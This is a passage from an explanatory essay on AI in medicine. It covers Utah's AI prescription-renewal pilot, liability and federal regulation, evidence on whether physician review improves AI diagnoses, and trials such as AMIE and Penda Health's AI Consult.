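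The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to help evaluate the results. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

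The officials' reply addresses the objection only for phase 1. They defended the pilot by pointing to the physician's approval, which the pilot is designed to remove, so their defense gives no reason to think that phases 2 and 3 would be safe.

However, many renewals are more hurried than the ideal the board describes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its memorandum that a covering clinician in an ordinary practice often works through a queue of requests and looks only briefly at recent tests or changes in the patient's health. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and interactions might do better. Delay is also risky, because some patients stop taking a drug they can't easily renew. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their drugs as prescribed. Nobody has shown that the pilot reduces this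 number, and many people stop for other reasons, such as cost or side effects.

### Blood tests the software can't see

In an August 2026 critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarized by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues note that the public documents don't show that Doctronic's AI can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. Yet some drugs on its list, such as levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone) and sacubitril-valsartan (a heart failure drug), need blood tests to be safe. They add that the system's rules can't escalate a case based on data the system can't access.

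A patient may feel fine and not yet know that her last blood test showed too much thyroid hormone. Under the agreement, the AI asks whether she has had the recommended tests, and she truthfully answers yes. A rule that escalates abnormal results would never be triggered, because the AI has only her answer and not the result.

This also limits what the agreement rates can show. The reviewing physicians judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered. If a blood test was missing, they could have agreed with the AI 100% of the time while both overlooked the same problem. An approving physician adds most when they know something the AI doesn't. For example, a patient's own doctor might notice an abnormal blood test in the patient's record.

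The state office accepts much of this. It writes in the memorandum that a decision made with the full medical record is in principle easier to defend. Emergency physicians and pharmacists also often work without the record, but they can examine the patient or may know them. The office concedes that test results over time matter most in long-term illness, the kind Doctronic's patients have.

It considered three options. The first would let the AI renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The second would encourage both but let patients decline, and the third would change nothing. The office recommended the second option. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement might exclude the people who could benefit most from easier renewals.

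The office reasoned partly that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That isn't quite true, since levothyroxine, which needs such monitoring, was on the original list and the state hasn't reported removing it. The same memorandum proposes new test requirements for drugs on the list. Patients on the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill, and those on the blood thinner apixaban would need current laboratory values before some later refills. Both groups would have to see a physician around day 90. If the state adopts these rules, the AI could act alone for only part of a patient's treatment with such drugs.

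### Who answers for a bad renewal

Jaiswal and colleagues find that responsibility for a mistake in an AI renewal is spread over five parties: the company that built the software, the physician it hired to check earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy, and the patient, who had to agree to the terms of service. When a physician makes the mistake, the patient knows whom to blame and which board to complain to.

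Those terms made it difficult for patients to bring a claim. In May, the office found that the terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, ruled out malpractice liability for the company, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who paid $4 a month could therefore claim no more than $200. The office proposed removing these protections for renewals, and it now states in its FAQ that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. But in August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required arbitration.

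Utah's main safeguards are that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that the company must have malpractice insurance or insure itself. The physician's name is less of a safeguard than it appears, because under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of the AI's renewals, as long as the physician doesn't deal directly with the patient. In phase 3, the named physician may never have seen the request and may not risk their license if the renewal was wrong.

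The agreement leaves the patient free to sue. The Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear how a court would rule, because courts have had few such cases. A patient might also struggle to prove what happened, since the state has exempted Doctronic's AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. The log of the AI's decisions could serve as evidence instead, if the patient can get it.

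The insurance requirement seems more useful than the named physician. It puts the cost on the company that designs the AI and chooses when it escalates, as the developer's contract does for LumineticsCore. It also fits the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, in which prescribers held organizations more responsible than individuals in every scenario.

### Federal permission and a license for AI

Utah can suspend only its own rules, so federal law still applies under the agreement. Federal law also reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, and the FDA regulates software that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready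 to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The FDA's inaction is easier to justify while a physician approves each renewal. The 2016 exemption for decision support covers software whose reasoning a clinician can review independently. In phase 3, no clinician would review most renewals, so the exemption would be much harder to claim.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. Utah's agreement might meet the first condition, but Doctronic would still need to meet the second. The bill would therefore give AI prescribing a firmer legal basis but also add a federal check that the pilot now lacks.

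Another approach is to license the AI much as states license physicians. In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania calls Utah's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he thinks an AI should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians.

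Utah's agreements lack a common standard for every company and a body with the power to discipline the AI's owner. A license could provide both. But a company can replace its model overnight after it passes an exam, while a physician changes little from one month to the next, so a licensing body would have to decide which updates require a new test. Testing every update would delay improvements for patients, but if the body tested only large updates, it would have to trust the company to identify them.

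Utah's stages are closer to a physician's residency, in which trainees get more freedom as they gain experience. An advantage is that they test the AI on the patients and drugs it will handle. But the same problem applies, because 250 approved renewals are evidence about the version of the AI that made them. Doctronic plans to adjust its AI to approve more requests, and it hopes to add injectable drugs to the list. If the earlier approvals still counted after such a change, the AI could reach phase 2 partly on the basis of renewals made by a more cautious version.

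## Diagnosis and treatment advice from language models

When Utah's officials defended the Doctronic pilot, they assumed that a physician's approval improves the AI's decisions. That is doubtful if the AI is better at the task than the physician, because the physician may catch some of its mistakes but may also overrule it when it is right.

The problem is most pressing with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can interview a patient, suggest a diagnosis, and recommend tests and treatment for almost any illness. In many experiments they do this better than physicians.

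### The case for leaving the physician out

In their *JAMA* essay of August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that keeping a physician in charge may soon harm patients. According to Medical Economics, they think language models already outperform physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing several chronic diseases. They say the models keep improving, while physicians who rely on them may lose skill. They also say that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two working together. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

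Much of the essay's evidence compares AI with physicians on test cases. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) conducted 159 simulated consultations, and physicians rated it favorably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19% lower cost per case. The essay also cites the voice assistant that adjusted insulin doses.

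These gaps probably exaggerate AI's lead in an ordinary clinic. The o3 and Microsoft cases were unusually hard, and the physicians in the Microsoft comparison had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. An internist who solves 16% of such cases will correctly diagnose a larger share of ordinary patients. Emanuel and his coauthors acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for example on cases with atypical features.

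Three of the four authors have business interests in health care or AI. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, according to Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). Vinod Khosla has also invested in Curai, which could profit directly if regulators stopped requiring a physician's approval. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in health care, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic.

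### Do people make good AI worse?

Emanuel and his coauthors rely on two reviews for their claim that when an AI outperforms a physician, adding the physician worsens the results. The larger review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened them when the AI was better.

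One of the studies they discuss, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. On the hotel reviews, people were only slightly more accurate than chance, so they were not well equipped to judge which of the AI's answers to reject. The AI's help still raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points. For a hospital choosing between AI advice and no AI, that gain is the relevant figure. The four points lost compared with the AI alone matter only if the hospital could let the AI decide by itself.

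The review is limited as evidence about medicine because it covers every field, with studies from January 2020 to June 2023, and only about 20 of its 106 experiments were medical. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because in a small experiment the better of two scores is partly luck. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the review provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task. On average, those teams did better than people or AI alone, but this could be due to chance.

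*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the same 74 papers and also objects that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. A physician who has used a program for a year might do better than a volunteer who first used it an hour ago.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that includes language models. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second result depends on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though other features of those experiments could explain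 this.

The other review cited in the *JAMA* essay, by Liu and colleagues (2025), covers 52 clinical studies. As Medical Economics quotes it, teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This is weaker than what Emanuel and his coauthors need, because a team that does not outperform the AI may still equal it. According to a summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

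A later experiment is just as inconclusive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between physicians with AI help and the AI alone. The physicians' odds of a correct diagnosis could have been anywhere from less than half the AI's to more than three times as high. So there is fair evidence that physicians usually don't improve the accuracy of an AI that outperforms them, but the evidence that they reduce it comes mostly from outside medicine.

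### The arithmetic of review

Reviewing an AI's answers improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A physician reviews them all, corrects half of the 100 errors and overturns 6% of the 900 correct answers. The review removes 50 errors and adds 54, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6%. If each case takes two minutes, the review takes about 33 hours.

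Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds, so that (1 − *a*)*c* = *aw*. This gives:

break-even *w* = *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

In the example, the limit is 0.5 × 0.1/0.9, or about 5.6%. A physician improves the results by wrongly overturning a smaller share of correct answers than that, and worsens them if the share is larger. The next table shows how the limit shrinks as the AI improves.

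| AI's accuracy | Limit if the reviewer corrects half the errors | Limit if the reviewer corrects a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.4% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A physician who corrected half of its errors could wrongly overturn only one correct answer in 2,000 without lowering overall accuracy. Few physicians are likely to be that restrained, so his argument is sound for an AI this accurate.

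An AI that is more accurate than the physician can still benefit from the physician's review. An AI with 70% accuracy makes many errors, and even a physician who wrongly overturns one in five of its correct answers can do more good than harm if they recognize enough of those errors. Recognizing an error is a different skill from reaching the diagnosis unaided. For example, a physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that the AI has overlooked a drug the patient takes.

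The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If the 50 errors the physician corrects are missed heart attacks and the 54 new ones are unnecessary blood tests, patients are much better off despite the lower accuracy. Similarly, the dermatologists who checked DERM's discharges overturned many of them and found few cancers among those. They would score poorly by this formula, but their mistakes mostly led to a further assessment or a biopsy.

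### Bad advice followed and good advice refused

Physicians sometimes undervalue AI advice and sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and both mistakes can occur in the same experiment. Gaube and colleagues (2021) asked 265 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays using written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI and some as coming from a radiologist. The radiologists in the study rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Yet wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate under either label, including those of the radiologists.

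This combines automation bias with its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate. Emanuel and his coauthors write that about three-quarters of studies of algorithm aversion found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

In another X-ray experiment, AI help did not improve radiologists' average accuracy, mainly because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described the experiment in a lecture summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. By one common measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists. They benefited most when they were unsure and the AI's prediction was confident. When its prediction was uncertain, the AI's advice made them less accurate.

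Rajpurkar therefore proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when they are unsure. To see why dividing the cases can help, suppose the AI in the earlier example is confident in 800 of the 1,000 cases and right in 776 of them (97%). It is not confident in the other 200 and is right in 124 of them (62%). The physician is the same as before.

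| What the physician reviews | Errors removed | Errors added | Final accuracy | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| All 1,000 cases | 50 | 54 | 89.6% | 33 |
| The 200 unsure cases | 38 | 7 | 93.1% | 7 |

Selective review gives the best accuracy and takes a fifth as long as full review. Patients in the 800 cases where the AI is confident don't have to wait for a physician. But because this arrangement is escalation-only, no physician sees the 24 cases where the AI is confident but wrong unless the hospital checks a sample. The gain also depends on the AI being less confident in cases where it is more likely to be wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 cases, reviewing a fifth of the cases would do no good.

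Physicians may also become worse reviewers over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22% of procedures, down from 28% before the AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed. If the loss is real, physicians will catch fewer of the AI's errors and be less able to take over when it fails. Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need physicians who can work without AI during power outages and cyberattacks.

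### Patients who don't know what matters

The 90% figure in these calculations is an assumption, and nobody knows how accurate language models are across ordinary medical practice. The cardiologist Eric Topol said the essay's claim "remains unproven" because its studies weren't based on real-world medicine. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, said some of the studies contradict the authors, as reported in IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). He cited an Oxford study in which members of the public struggled to get the medical advice they needed from chatbots.

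In that study, a language model did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described a medical scenario to it than when it received the written case directly. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, agrees with Emanuel that AI often beats physicians when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts. But he argues that patients usually don't know which facts are important, so a physician has to draw them out.

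In Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that the Oxford participants were describing someone else's symptoms. One scenario described the worst headache of the patient's life, and the participant told the AI about a "bad headache", whereas a patient who really had that headache would have said it was the worst of their life. They add that AMIE was better than physicians at getting the facts by asking questions.

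Their reply is only partly convincing, because AMIE's patients were actors, who also described symptoms they didn't have. A more important difference may be that AMIE led the conversation. A program that asks how a headache started can get an answer the patient wouldn't have volunteered. The Oxford result is therefore a good reason not to assume that a chatbot works as well as a structured interview, but it doesn't show that a physician has to do the interviewing.

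They also cite a study of real patients by Zeltzer and colleagues, who examined 461 virtual urgent care visits. In each visit, an AI questioned the patient by chat and recommended treatment, then a physician saw the patient and decided. Other physicians rated the AI's recommendations better than the final decisions, even though the deciding physicians had access to the AI's advice.

Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and that the judges were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. The physicians had access to the AI's advice but may not have read it. The study is still some of the best evidence for the *JAMA* argument, and it best supports a narrow version in which the AI decides simple cases and leaves those it is unsure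 about to physicians.

Better recommendations may also fail to make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws on decades of efforts to improve hospital care. Hospitals often adopted measures of good practice, such as whether a physician followed a guideline, that turned out to have little connection with how patients fared. He thinks researchers are repeating this mistake when they score an AI on its diagnoses or its choice of tests. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, supports his view. It found that most of the studies used short-term measures of the task itself rather than patients' outcomes.

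### AMIE asks and a physician approves

Google researchers have tested a version of AMIE that leaves the decision to a physician (Vedadi et al., *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). AMIE interviews the patient by text chat but may not give individual medical advice. It then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads these, edits them if necessary, and approves what the patient will receive before it is sent.

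In 60 scenarios with patient actors, the researchers compared AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who followed the same rules. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than the clinicians, and the decisions in its cases were also better after supervising physicians reviewed them. But clinicians don't normally interview a patient while withholding all advice, so the comparison may have favored AMIE.

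The supervising physicians spent less time on each case than physicians had spent on full consultations in earlier work, and they spent it reading and editing rather than talking with the patient. They no longer had to be available at the same time as the patient, so they could review cases between other appointments. However, the patient had to wait for the physician instead of getting an answer at the end of the conversation.

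Whether this is faster for the patient depends on the queue. If a consultation takes 15 minutes and a review takes 6, a fully booked physician could review ten cases an hour instead of seeing four patients, so a clinic with a long waiting list could clear it much sooner. A patient who could already see the physician the same day might gain nothing. A physician who only reads the transcript also can't see that the patient looks pale or hesitates before answering, and accuracy scores may not reflect this loss.

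### A second check in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician sees the patient and makes a plan, and then a language model checks the plan. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a one-year internship and rarely have a senior colleague to ask.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AI Consult. Each time the clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the history, diagnosis or drugs, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The clinician then sees a green mark if there is no concern, or a yellow one if there is advice they can choose to open. For a serious problem, the clinician must read and acknowledge a red message before continuing. The clinician makes the final decision on whether to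 change the plan.

The timing of the advice mattered a great deal. In an early design, the AI checked the plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and didn't want to take it back. Penda moved the checks earlier, chose a fast model over one that reasons for longer, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also had to coach some clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because they were used to writing them after the patient had gone to collect the drugs.

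Clinicians ignored many red messages in the first month. Penda responded by coaching them and showing each one how often they left red messages unresolved compared with colleagues. Independent physicians who read a sample of notes from the study's 39,849 visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of visits that initially triggered a red message also fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the AI rather than losing skill. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it.

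Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported a later randomized trial, without the extra incentives, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days.

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures | 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) |
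| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Antibiotic cost per patient | $3.85 | $3.71 |

Treatment failure meant, for example, that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription. The two groups came from a different mix of clinics, and after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. This could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The notes were clearly better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

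Ranji cites this trial as an example of a better process without a better outcome. The two Penda studies together suggest one reason. Korom and colleagues report that the tool reduced treatment errors by 13%, or about one fewer error for every 14 visits. Reviewers must therefore have judged that more than half of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, yet only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of these errors evidently do no visible harm within two weeks, perhaps because many illnesses in primary care get better anyway, so preventing one error in eight would have little effect on treatment failures.

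The trial was also too small to settle the question. Its designers hoped to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000 patients. The best estimate was five fewer per 1,000, which would still be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents a patient.

AI Consult did not save clinicians time. The median consultation took 11 minutes both with and without it, but consultations were slightly longer with the AI, by at most about a minute. Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so an extra minute on each would add about 17 hours of clinicians' work a day. Clinicians also moved some of their note-writing from after the visit to during it. A tool that interrupts clinicians only to report problems is unlikely to shorten visits. It could save time later if fewer patients had to come back, but the trial found no clear sign of that.

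The trial also offers some support for Emanuel's side. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red messages and judged 918 to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 195, which leaves at least 723 of the 918 that they did not fully follow. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Patients might have done better if clinicians had followed more of the advice, but treatment failures were rare, so the difference would probably have been small. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether that would have been better or worse than leaving the clinician in charge.

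### Emergency records in Boston

Primary care patients often recover whatever the clinician does, but a wrong diagnosis in an emergency department can be fatal within hours. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Science*, tested an OpenAI model on real patients' records from a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced physicians suggested diagnoses using only what was in the record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency physician did, and when the patient was admitted to the hospital. Other physicians scored the answers without knowing which came from the AI.

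The AI's lead was widest at the first assessment, when the least information was available. It identified the right diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, compared with roughly half for the physicians. The records were real and untidy, which partly answers the objection about carefully prepared cases. But somebody had already questioned the patients and decided what to write down. The physicians in the comparison also had only the record, whereas a physician on duty could have gone to see the patient.

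An AI that is right two-thirds of the time is a poor candidate for pure reliance, even if it is more accurate than the physicians. By the formula for review, a physician who corrected half of its errors could wrongly overturn almost a quarter of its correct answers and still improve overall accuracy. Partial reliance makes most sense here, because the AI may suggest a diagnosis nobody has thought of, and the physician can order a test to check it.

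Nobody used the AI's answers to treat these patients, so the study doesn't show whether they would change how long physicians spend on a case. An early suggestion would probably add a little reading. It might save hours later if it led the physician to the right test sooner, or add hours if it led to tests for diseases the patient didn't have. A trial would have to measure the time from arrival to the right treatment, as the Houston researchers did for stroke.

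### Who decides on treatment

Medical organizations mostly defend the physician's final say on grounds other than accuracy. The American College of Physicians says AI should "complement and not supplant" physicians' decisions. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte says he doesn't think performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine. The framework the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals.

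The physicians Parsons and Rodman make a similar argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses physicians at diagnosis. But somebody has to weigh the patient's situation, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result, and they believe an AI can't do this however accurate it becomes.

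Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping physicians involved leads to avoidable deaths. They cite an estimate that physicians make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. Wachter thinks they undervalue what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and underestimate how much patients will continue to want it.

The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. Suppose an AI concludes that an 84-year-old woman has bowel cancer. If it is right more often than her physician, and the physician's corrections do more harm than good, there is little reason to let the physician overrule the diagnosis. Whether she should have an operation also depends on how she feels about months of recovery and what she wants from the time she has left. She and her physician can decide against surgery without disputing that she has cancer. A hospital could therefore give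 the AI the final say on some diagnoses and leave treatment to the patient and physician. The physician would still need a way to report facts the AI didn't have, such as a mislabeled biopsy sample.

This division is harder to make when the diagnosis leaves little choice of treatment, as with the bladder infection in the walk-in clinic. A physician who can't dispute the diagnosis then has little left to decide, and someone else has to be responsible for the AI's mistakes. Emanuel agrees that liability, regulation and payment have to be settled before AI can practice widely on its own. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considered evaluating medical devices based on generative AI in much the same way as physicians, an idea similar to the proposals for licensing clinical AI.
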